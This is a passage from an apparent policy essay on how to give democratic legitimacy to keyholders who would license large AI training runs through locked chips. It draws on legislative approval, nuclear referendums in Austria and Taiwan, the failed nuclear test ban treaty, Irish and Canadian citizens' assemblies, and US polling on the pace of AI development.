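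The overseers would also need better conditions than Rockefeller had. They should be able to consult lawyers and engineers with security clearance, file an objection and get a written answer. Other members of the intelligence committees should see the objection by a fixed date. None of this would let the overseers stop a run, but it would address Rockefeller's complaint that he could not judge what he had heard.

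A legislative key would reverse the default. A president who wanted a run that Congress opposed would need a majority in both houses, and perhaps 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, instead of just 34 loyal senators. A legislative key would also have more input legitimacy than any other arrangement considered so far, because named representatives would have to vote for each approval. But it would not protect against a president whose party controls both houses and does what he wants, which is the kind of capture insulated keyholders are meant to prevent. And because approval would require a law, the president could veto runs that Congress wanted.

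Secrecy is a harder problem, because 535 people cannot vote on a project that only eight may know about. Mast's June amendment offers a partial solution: a joint resolution may name only the buyer and the number and type of chips, so members could debate a sale in public without publishing the rest of the licence file. A resolution on compute could likewise name only the operator and the amount of computing, but for some military projects even that would reveal too much. Congress puts secret spending in a classified annex that members can read in a secure room, though few do.

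*Chadha* almost certainly bars a congressional committee from holding the legislative key, and in 1991 the Supreme Court also struck down a board of nine members of Congress who could veto decisions of the authority that runs Washington's airports. Having an executive official sign once Congress has enacted its approval carries the least legal risk, but the president could order that official to sign without the approval. A court clerk might be safer from such an order, though no court has decided whether a clerk could hold the key.

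Congress, which passed fewer than 300 laws in 2023 and 2024 combined, is also too slow to approve short licences one at a time. It would have to approve something larger, such as the total compute that the executive branch may use for its own AI systems over two years. The Constitution already limits army funding to two years at a time, so that no president can keep an army without Congress's renewed consent. If AI systems can do soldiers' work, the same reasoning applies to the compute that runs them.

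The danger is that an unrelated quarrel might keep Congress from renewing the total. In the autumn of 2025, a dispute over health insurance subsidies shut down much of the government for 43 days. A law could let existing public services continue at their old level during such a gap while blocking anything larger.

Emergencies would need an exception, and expiring licences have an advantage over earlier laws in limiting it. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In November 2025, when that deadline had been reached, the administration told Congress that its attacks on suspected drug boats did not count as hostilities. A president could hold a single emergency licence that lasted a week and could not be renewed without Congress. The chips would stop when the licence expired, even if the president's lawyers argued that the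 deadline did not apply.

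## Approval by referendum and by treaty: nuclear power and the nuclear test ban

If Congress had to renew the government's compute every two years, its members would consent on the voters' behalf. A country could instead ask voters directly whether they want keyholders at all, or put the scheme into a treaty, which in the United States needs far more than a simple majority of senators. Either route is supposed to give an institution a stronger basis than an ordinary law does. Governments have tried both with nuclear technology. Austrians voted in 1978 on a finished power station, Taiwan has held four votes on nuclear power since 2018, and the US Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999.

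### A finished reactor that never opened

Construction of the Zwentendorf plant, on the Danube west of Vienna, began in 1972 with hardly any opposition. Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, reports that more than half the people in the region favoured it in the early 1970s and another 30% or more did not mind either way. In 1976, as doubts grew, Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government held public meetings around the country, believing that critics lacked information. Critics filled the halls and challenged the experts in front of the national press, so the meetings helped the opposition spread.

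Kreisky wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for opening the plant, but the party's leader, Josef Taus, broke off the talks in 1978. The party still supported nuclear power in principle but now said the safety questions were unresolved. Bayer thinks the motive was largely electoral, because Sweden's opposition had used the same issue in 1976, the year it won power. Kreisky had enough votes in parliament to open the plant alone. But he would then have taken all the blame for a project both parties had started, so he called a referendum.

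By then the plant was complete and had every permit it needed. According to PLAGE's *Austria’s 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, an account by an anti-nuclear campaign group, the strongest argument for a yes vote was that the country could not waste so much money.

The referendum then also became a vote on Kreisky. Shortly before polling day he told reporters, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign", as quoted in *1974–1978* by hdgö, Austria's museum of contemporary history. The possibility that he would resign gave conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote against it.

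On 5 November, 50.5% voted no on a turnout of 64%, although polls had predicted a clear yes. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, so the plant would have opened if one voter in 200 had switched sides.

Many Austrians still believe that Kreisky's hint decided the result. PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* disputes this with a 1980 poll of 1,500 people, in which 52.5% still opposed the plant. Opponents were also more likely than supporters to say they might stay at home, and the pollsters thought most of these potential abstainers were Social Democrats who did not want to vote against their own party. If so, loyalty to Kreisky may have reduced the no vote. But the poll was taken nearly two years after the referendum and can't show why people voted as they did in 1978. Bayer puts more weight on the People's Party, which told its supporters to follow their consciences.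 Many supporters in its strongholds did not vote.

### Why a margin of one per cent lasted

In December 1978 parliament unanimously banned nuclear power stations, including the one already built. Kreisky stayed in office and won his biggest election victory the following May.

The public was less settled on the matter than parliament. Bayer found that opinion moved clearly in favour of opening the plant in the early 1980s, and in March 1985 the Social Democrats proposed a second referendum. Both main parties had said that only another referendum could undo the first, and the Social Democrats had accepted that calling one would take two-thirds of parliament. The motion failed because it passed by only 91 votes to 90, well short of two-thirds. Thirteen months later the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and within days leading politicians who had supported Zwentendorf gave up for good on the plant,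 which had cost about a billion euros in today's currency. Austria wrote the ban into its constitution in 1999.

The referendum result therefore lasted because the parties made it hard to reverse, and then because of an accident in another country. Bayer concludes that Austria's anti-nuclear consensus came mostly from the parties, and less from the protesters or the voters. This is an uncomfortable precedent for a keyholder scheme, because if a bare majority can create the keyholders and only a supermajority can abolish them, 50.5% of voters in one referendum can bind a larger majority years later.

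### Taiwan: 74% in favour, and defeated

The Democratic Progressive Party, which has opposed nuclear power since its foundation in 1986, came to power in Taiwan in 2016 and set a legal deadline of 2025 for closing every reactor. In November 2018 voters repealed the deadline in a referendum. Two months later the economy minister said there would still be no restarts or extensions, citing "strong public objection", according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The repeal did not require anyone to keep a reactor running, and the reactors went on closing as their 40-year licences expired.

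Taiwan's last nuclear reactor, at the Maanshan plant, stopped on 17 May 2025. Within days the opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, called a referendum on whether Maanshan should continue operating if the regulator confirmed that it was safe. When people voted on 23 August, the reactor had been off for three months.

A referendum proposal passes in Taiwan if the yes votes outnumber the no votes and equal at least a quarter of the number of eligible voters. About 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no. The yes side had 74% of the valid votes but needed 5 million votes, so the proposal failed. Turnout was under 30%.

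Seven months after the defeat, President William Lai, from the party that had shut the reactors, announced that restart plans for two plants would go to the regulator, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The opposition then put a broader question on the ballot for the local elections of 28 November 2026. This time, by the preliminary count, 62% of voters said yes, and the proposal passed easily because turnout was 63%. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) attributes the difference to a 2025 change in the law that let referendums share a date with elections again. The no vote tripled to 4.56 million, so the low 2025 figure was a poor guide to how many people objected.

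| Vote | Yes, share of valid votes | Yes, share of the electorate | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | 49.5% | 31% | Rejected | Parliament banned nuclear power |
| Lithuania, 2008 | 91% | 43% | Failed on turnout | The plant closed the next year |
| Taiwan, 2018 | 59.5% | 30% | Passed | Reactors kept closing |
| Taiwan, 2025 | 74% | 22% | Failed to reach a quarter of the electorate | The government moved towards a restart |
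| Taiwan, 2026 | 62% | 37% | Passed | The cabinet set conditions for a restart |

The Lithuanian vote on keeping the Ignalina nuclear plant open longer shows how badly a turnout rule can work. The result counted only if more than half the electorate took part, and 48.4% did. About 42,000 more voters would have made it valid even if they had all voted no, so opponents could do more by staying at home than by voting. Taiwan's rule is better because a no vote can never help a proposal pass. It works much like a cryptographic threshold, which counts approvals against the full number of keyholders, so an absence has the same effect as a refusal.

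### Putting keyholders on a ballot

It makes sense to ask voters about compute keys before manufacturers build the locks into chips. Austrian voters showed that people can reject a reactor even after the money has been spent. That was expensive, but it didn't disrupt the existing power supply. If voters rejected the keyholders after data centres had filled up with chips that need licences, somebody would have to decide whether those chips should stop or run without licences. Unless the ballot specified which, the government would decide the most important consequence of a no vote.

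The wording of a referendum is just as easy to get wrong. Taiwan's 2025 question named one plant and made its operation conditional on a regulator's finding. The 2026 question asked about ending the nuclear-free policy through the "use of nuclear power to revitalise the economy", which put a benefit into the question and named no reactor. The cabinet could say it respected the result and still insist on three conditions before any restart, one of them "social consensus", according to ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026). A vote for "independent keyholders to protect the public from dangerous AI" would have the same defects. It would probably pass, and a government could then appoint almost anyone and say the people had approved.

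Politicians can also use a referendum for other purposes. The political scientist Wei-hao Huang told ABC News that he had barely seen the nuclear question mentioned in the 2026 campaign, and that the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, had used it to bring out its supporters for the local elections. More seriously, a popular president could ask voters to abolish the posts of keyholders who had refused him a licence. Requiring two votes, with a general election between them, would at least slow this down.

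Even a fair national vote leaves out people across the border. In the mid-1970s about 20,000 people demonstrated in Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, against a Swiss reactor planned a few kilometres away, on which they had no vote. Several countries can consent at once only through an agreement between their governments.

### Sixty-seven senators

The United States has never held a national referendum. Its Constitution has no procedure for one, but it does make treaties hard to approve. The president negotiates and signs a treaty but may ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 are present, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. If ten are absent, approval takes 60 votes and 31 senators can block it.

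Thirty-four senators are also enough to sustain a president's veto. With a treaty, the same number can stop the president.

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it there for two years because he wanted the Senate to deal with other treaties first. Democrats kept demanding a vote, and at the end of September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them one within two weeks. They accepted before counting their support. When they saw they would lose, Clinton asked for a delay, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one. But the Senate could change the agreed schedule only by unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused.

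On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it.

Opponents made two main arguments. They doubted that anyone could detect very small tests, so a country that cheated might gain an advantage while the United States obeyed the treaty. They also doubted that American laboratories could keep old warheads reliable without occasional test explosions, since the programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments meant to replace testing was still new. Supporters replied that a ban would preserve the United States' lead, because it had carried out more tests than any other country and had already stopped, and that it could withdraw if its supreme interests required.

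The evidence since then has mostly favoured the supporters. A National Academies panel concluded in 2012 that the United States could maintain its weapons without explosive tests, and the treaty's monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests. Very small explosions remain hard to detect, so the opponents' first argument still has some force.

Both arguments would come up again, in a new form, over compute keys. A senator would ask whether anyone could find a hidden data centre full of chips without locks, and whether the country could stay ahead while foreign governments held some of the keys. Engineers could not yet answer the first question well, because so few of the mechanisms exist.

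### A treaty that one country can hold up

American approval alone would not have brought the test ban into force. The treaty names 44 countries that had nuclear reactors or research programmes in the 1990s, and all of them must ratify it, so any one can block it. By 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia had ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.

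A preparatory commission in Vienna already runs the treaty's monitoring stations, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and held to that for decades after the Senate voted against the treaty, but the halt depended on each president's choice. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered testing to resume.

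The Senate had approved an earlier treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, under the same rule by 80 votes to 19, within two months of its signing. That treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so the weapons laboratories could keep testing. Countries could detect the banned tests from outside each other's territory, and only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect. A compute treaty that covered only very large training runs, and took effect once the few countries with the most chips had ratified it, would have a better chance than one that waited for every country.

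### The same vote with the opposite result

The test ban would have lost even under a simple majority rule, so its defeat shows little about the effect of the two-thirds requirement. Two other Senate votes, both 61 to 38, show that effect more clearly. In 2012 a United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people failed because it was five votes short of two-thirds. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) passed in 1993 because Clinton had submitted it as ordinary legislation, which did not need two-thirds.

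The usual way around the treaty rule is to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation. That takes a majority in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate, instead of the 67 senators needed for a treaty. It also gives the House of Representatives a vote, which the treaty procedure does not. Congress has used this method for weapons agreements as well as trade agreements. In 1972 it passed a joint resolution approving a five-year limit on nuclear missile launchers that the United States had agreed with the Soviet Union.

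A president can also make an executive agreement without a vote. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again, effective January 2026. A keyholder body that lost and regained its largest member like this could hardly plan a year ahead. An executive agreement might also be unlawful. A 1961 arms control statute allows a president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way only by treaty or with authority from Congress, and a court or a hostile senator could argue that this covers a limit on military AI training.

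| Route | Approval needed | Smallest group in Congress that can block it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | 34 senators | In practice, the president |
| Agreement approved by legislation | Both houses, usually with 60 senators | 41 senators, or half the House | Often the president; repealing the statute takes a new law |
| Executive agreement | The president | Nobody, without passing a law | Any later president |
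| Domestic statute | Both houses and the president | 41 senators, or half the House | A new law |

The last column shows a serious weakness of treaties as a check on presidents. It takes 67 senators to enter a treaty, but presidents have repeatedly withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. George W. Bush ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote, and when senators sued Jimmy Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court threw the case out in 1979. A 2023 law forbids presidents to leave NATO without congressional consent, but it is unclear whether such a law is constitutional. A treaty on compute keys would start with a strong mandate from the Senate's supermajority, but a president who wanted the keys could cancel it without the Senate.

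A president could not cancel a domestic statute, and a treaty such as Forethought's draft for an AGI project would probably need one. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that courts cannot enforce some treaties as domestic law unless Congress passes legislation, and the law would have to require chipmakers to build the locks. If that statute required the locks whether or not the treaty survived, the chips would still need signatures after a president withdrew from the treaty. Foreign keyholders might then be the only people able to sign, so Congress would have to provide for that in advance.

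If the Constitution gives the president the power to dismiss American keyholders, no treaty or statute could protect them, because both rank below the Constitution, but an amendment could. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block it, and the 13 smallest have less than 5% of the population. It would give keyholders the broadest and most durable mandate of any option, but in a country this divided it is also the least likely to pass.

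### Consenting to what nobody can see

Some people think these votes ask too much of voters. Much of what keyholders would need to know is classified, and the rest changes every few months. A limit on training runs that voters approved one year could cover quite different models two years later. Elected representatives may not be much better placed to judge. In 1999 senators could hear secret briefings on warheads and seismic sensors, but they still voted almost entirely along party lines.

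The usual reply is that voters approve the institution and leave each decision to it. Nobody needs a security clearance to judge how many keyholders there should be, who appoints them, how many must sign, or what happens to the chips if they disagree. Taiwan's 2025 referendum took this form, asking voters whether they wanted the reactor if the regulator was satisfied that it was safe. People can also know their own interests without understanding the engineering. In Austria, industrial areas leaned towards the plant and farming areas against it, and support rose with distance from the nearest nuclear site, at home or abroad. These look like judgements about who would gain and who would bear the risk, which experts have no better claim to make than voters do.

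The reply works only as long as the institution stays the one that people approved. It would soon become a different one if keyholders could change their own number or threshold, as some chip designs allow. So the ballot or treaty should fix the number of keyholders, the threshold and the limits of their power, and any change to these terms should need new approval from whoever first approved them. A body that studies the question beforehand, such as a citizens' assembly, could help draft the terms.

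Technical limits have to be easier to change than a constitution or a treaty. A limit on the number of operations used to train a model would soon be out of date if it were written into either one, since better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. Legislators could revise the limit by ordinary law within a range that voters had approved.

A scheme could also go back to the voters every eight years or so, giving a say to people who were too young or too uninformed the first time. The turnout rule would then matter again. Suppose the keyholders needed a yes from a quarter of the electorate to continue, and people voted as they did in Taiwan in August 2025. The keyholders would lose their powers even though three in four of those who voted wanted them to continue. If the ballot instead asked whether to abolish those powers, the same low turnout would leave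 them in place.

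## Citizens' assemblies: Ireland and the proposal for AI

If a citizens' assembly drafted a keyholder scheme, its members would be ordinary people chosen by lot, so a president could not fill it with allies and no member would have to win an election. Assemblies study a question, usually over several weekends, and make recommendations. Ireland has held six referendums that grew out of such bodies, of which three passed and three failed.

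### Ninety-nine people and a ban on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters put a near-total ban on abortion, the Eighth Amendment, into their constitution. Only another referendum could remove it, and for decades most party leaders avoided the subject. In July 2016 both houses of parliament approved an assembly "without participation by politicians", according to the Citizens' Assembly website, and asked it to consider abortion and four other topics.

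The government appointed Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, as chair. A polling company recruited 99 members to match the census in gender, age, social class and region, according to the OECD's *The Irish Citizens Assembly*. The company did not select members for their views on abortion.

The members spent five weekends on abortion between October 2016 and April 2017. They questioned doctors and lawyers, heard from campaigners on both sides and talked at small tables with a facilitator. The Citizens' Assembly's *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) describes how, at the last meeting, they agreed on the content and wording of the ballot papers before voting. 87% voted against keeping the ban as it stood, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, most of them favouring a limit of 12 or 22 weeks.

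Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* reported that the Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" that had "abandoned even the pretence of balance". Some commentators thought the recommendations were far too liberal for the country. In early 2018, long after the abortion votes, a recruiter filled seven vacancies through personal contacts instead of at random. The episode shows that someone who wanted to capture an assembly might start with recruitment.

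Politicians did not have to accept any of the assembly's recommendations. According to the Council of Europe, a committee of both houses spent the autumn of 2017 reviewing the evidence again and recommended a referendum in December. The committee supported abortion on request up to 12 weeks but rejected the assembly's proposal to allow it on social and economic grounds up to 22 weeks. On 25 May 2018, 66% of voters approved the change (Carnegie UK, *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland*, 2026).

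The assembly probably changed few voters' minds directly. In an exit poll for RTÉ, the national broadcaster, three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly's main effect was probably on politicians, who learned that a cross-section of the public, given time and evidence, would go further than they had dared to.

### When voters reject an assembly's work

In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that had grown out of a later assembly, on gender equality. The first would have extended the constitution's protection of the family beyond marriage to "other durable relationships", and 68% voted no. The second would have replaced a passage about women's life within the home with one about care within families, and 74% voted no. Turnout was 44%, compared with 64% in 2018.

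One explanation is that the government changed the assembly's proposals. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's text committed the state only to "strive to support" care by family members, which angered many disability campaigners. Ministers also hurried the wording through parliament in January without the usual committee scrutiny, and could not say clearly what "durable relationship" meant.

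Others think the assembly and the political parties had both lost touch with the public. Nearly every party in parliament had supported a yes vote, so voting no was the obvious way for voters to show that they disagreed or simply disliked the government.

The care amendment departed further from the assembly's text and lost by a wider margin, which fits the first explanation. But the family amendment kept the assembly's central idea, that protection should not depend on marriage, and still lost by two to one. The assembly had also finished almost three years before the vote, so few voters can have been thinking of it.

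Two Canadian provinces offer a closer parallel to keyholders, because they asked assemblies to design an institution. In British Columbia, 160 randomly chosen people spent most of 2004 studying voting systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. The government put their proposal to a referendum unchanged, as it had promised.

| Vote | Proposal | Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | New voting system | 57.7% | Failed, as it needed 60% |
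| Ontario, 2007 | New voting system | 37% | Failed |
| British Columbia, 2009 | The 2005 proposal again | 39% | Failed |
| Ireland, 2015 | Same-sex marriage | 62% | Passed |
| Ireland, 2015 | Let people become president at 21 | 27% | Failed |
| Ireland, May 2018 | Abortion | 66% | Passed |
| Ireland, October 2018 | Remove the offence of blasphemy | 65% | Passed |
| Ireland, March 2024 | Wider definition of the family | 32% | Failed |
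| Ireland, March 2024 | Care within families | 26% | Failed |

The proposals on marriage, the presidency and blasphemy came from an earlier Irish convention in which a third of the members were politicians.

All four votes about how to choose people for public office failed, though British Columbia's first proposal won a majority. The three that passed concerned moral questions on which many people already had an opinion. Nine votes are too few to prove a pattern, but a ballot on compute keys would be more like the Canadian ones, because few people have a settled view on whether five or seven of nine keyholders should have to sign.

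### Trust from outside, and changes of mind inside

In late 2020, the Pew Research Center found that about three-quarters or more of people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany thought it important for their government to create citizens' assemblies. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues surveyed people in 15 Western European countries for a 2023 article and found that support was highest among those with less education and those who distrusted political elites. This is encouraging if assemblies are meant to win back people who have given up on politics. But support also depended on whether people expected an assembly to agree with them, so those who like the idea may not accept a result they oppose.

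This is a problem for anyone who hopes that an assembly will make a keyholder scheme legitimate. Winners accept most procedures, so legitimacy depends on whether the losers accept the decision too. They might include a company that cannot run its chips, or a voter who wanted the medicine those chips might have been used to find.

In British Columbia, some of the support for the citizens' assembly's proposal came from trust in its members. Researchers led by Fred Cutler found that voters in 2005 knew little about the proposed electoral system but were more likely to support it if they knew that ordinary people had designed it. Four years later, the same proposal got 39% of the vote. By then, an opposing campaign had money and memory of the assembly had faded.

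There is good evidence that people change their minds when they deliberate. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought a representative sample of 526 American voters to Texas for a long weekend of discussion called America in One Room. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Participants answered a private questionnaire and did not have to agree on a recommendation, so they had less reason than assembly members to go along with the group.

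Such large shifts are also a problem, because after a weekend of briefings the participants no longer think like the unbriefed public they represent. Defenders say this is the point, since it shows what the public would think if it had the time. Opponents can fairly reply that the participants formed their new views after hearing from experts whom somebody else chose.

### What Americans say about AI

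Polls are the main evidence of what the wider public wants from AI policy, and their results depend heavily on the wording. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five from 2026:

| Poll | What it asked | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly", too slowly or about right | 59% | 64% | 54% |
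| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or speed up | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | 64% | 76% | 54% |
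| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% | 82% | 59% |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked about the same thing eight days apart, and their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down and implied that the delay was temporary, while CBS's did neither. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

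So most Americans want more caution and would accept some delay to get it. But none of the five questions about pace covered who should decide. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. The shift among Democrats in Texas shows how quickly support for an attractive idea can disappear once people discuss it. An assembly could ask people who want a slowdown how much they would give up for it and whom they would trust to enforce it.

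### A witness to the race

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models and promised independent evaluators permanent access to the company's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. Eleven days later Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that such promises would not be enough, and proposed a global citizens' assembly.

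They describe a race between AI companies within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China to excuse the race between companies, since a company that slows down can be accused of letting China win.

Landemore and Tang argue that both races resemble a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone would prefer a share of the stag. A hunter goes after the hare only from fear that somebody else will. In an invented example with two AI developers, each might value the outcomes like this:

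| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the other developer holds back, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. With more developers, each must trust the others much more. If each of five developers thinks each of the others is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, which is just below two-thirds, so all five race.

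On this view, the developers need assurance instead of force. Landemore and Tang say that requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. The evaluators could provide the verification, but the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust their verdict, and a rival government has even less. The assembly is meant to be the witness that all parties trust. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

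If seats were allocated by population, an assembly of 99 would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The US government would probably prefer Forethought's nine-country plan, which would give the United States a majority by itself.

The argument depends on the numbers in the table. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each developer would do better to race whatever the other did, and assurance would not help. That is the prisoner's dilemma, and Landemore and Tang think people are wrong to see AI that way. President Trump seems to be one of those people. Hendrix quotes him telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than it looks. They may well be right, but an assembly can influence a government only if the government comes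 to agree.

### How anyone would be made to comply

A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had described a slower route to a global assembly. It would start with an online consultation through the big AI models, because OpenAI, Google and Meta can each reach around a billion people. Live online discussions would follow, then national assemblies and referendums, and finally a global assembly, with the United Nations as the natural convener. Together these steps would produce a constitution for AI.

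She expects this document to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments find embarrassing to violate. Countries and companies that refused to take part would also lose access to joint safety research and favourable terms for chips and computing.

The second penalty is a form of coercion that only governments could impose. It would work against a country that has to import its chips, but would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips.

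Tang's example supports the need for something firmer. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), published eight days before the joint essay, Tang compares AI companies' promises with the early response to the hole in the ozone layer. Companies changed their refrigerants only once the Montreal Protocol set a date. The protocol was a treaty between governments, and it restricted trade with countries that did not join.

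Independence would also be hard to achieve. A Chinese member who voted to criticise a Chinese company might face consequences on returning home, and organisers could not recruit freely in China without its government's permission. Secret ballots would protect individual members but would not keep the government from interfering with the lottery. In the online stage, the companies would have a conflict of interest, because their models would ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges that this first draft would have limited legitimacy, and points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected them. But those constitutions, unlike a declaration, created parliaments and courts that the people they excluded could eventually use.

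### Assemblies on AI so far

Taiwan has gone furthest in using citizens' assemblies for AI policy. In 2024, while Tang was digital minister, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used AI-generated celebrities. It then chose 447 people to match the population, and they met online in groups of ten. A proposal went forward only if its author could convince the other nine. According to Tang, 85% supported the final package and the rest said they could live with it, parties across the legislature backed it, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Tang ran the ministry responsible and so has an interest in presenting the assembly as a success. The fall also followed a law that made platforms check who was paying for advertisements, which the assembly could not have imposed. Tang says the ministry now holds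 assemblies for every category of AI risk.

Most other exercises have advised companies about their products. Landemore mentions Meta's forums, the first of which brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality. She also mentions a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an Anthropic model. She complains that Anthropic did not ask the public about the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026.

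At the global level, organisers have done more to prepare for citizens' assemblies on AI than to hold them. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, but that it would begin with climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring such assemblies into the United Nations' talks on AI, launched its proposals in Geneva in July 2026.

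### Could an assembly make compute keys acceptable?

Neither the Irish assembly of 2016 nor Taiwan's had an electorate or could enforce anything. They succeeded because elected politicians had asked them the question and were able to act on the answer. A single country could set up an assembly on compute keys in the same way. A global assembly could only give its recommendations to governments that had not agreed to follow them, including the two it is supposed to restrain.

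In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and later judging whether officials kept to them. They are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes speed, expertise and often secret information. By that reasoning, a national assembly should not sign licences, but it could help choose the threshold for granting them, because members could weigh the harm of wrongful approvals against that of wrongful refusals without knowing how a chip works.

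An assembly also disbands, so voters cannot punish its members if the keyholder system it designed turns out to be corrupt five years later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the attention that scholars such as Landemore give to temporary bodies chosen by lot, and argues for studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Unions, parties and campaign groups can keep watching an institution for decades. A new assembly every few years, with the power to demand the keyholders' records, would partly address this criticism.

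Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a commission of senior legislators, former officials, independent experts and representatives of industry and the public, which would report to Congress within six months. Its members would know more than randomly chosen citizens and could help pass the resulting law, but some would work for the companies the law would regulate. Ireland's assembly reached its decisions on abortion about six months after it first met, so an assembly need not be slower. Congress could have the commission work out several complete schemes and an assembly choose between them.

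An assembly's size would matter if public opinion were close. If 55% of the public preferred one scheme, a random group of 99 would contain a majority for the other about 16% of the time, and a group of 447, as in Taiwan, would do so less than 2% of the time. A larger group would not correct for biased briefings, so each side should be able to choose some of the experts.

Congress would then have to decide what to promise about changes to the assembly's chosen scheme. If it could rewrite the scheme freely, it might drop the protections while still presenting the result as the assembly's, much as the Irish government softened the text on care. It could promise a vote on the unaltered text, as British Columbia did, but lawyers and engineers would almost certainly find mistakes in a scheme this technical. A sensible compromise would be to call the same members back to approve or reject any changes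 before the vote.
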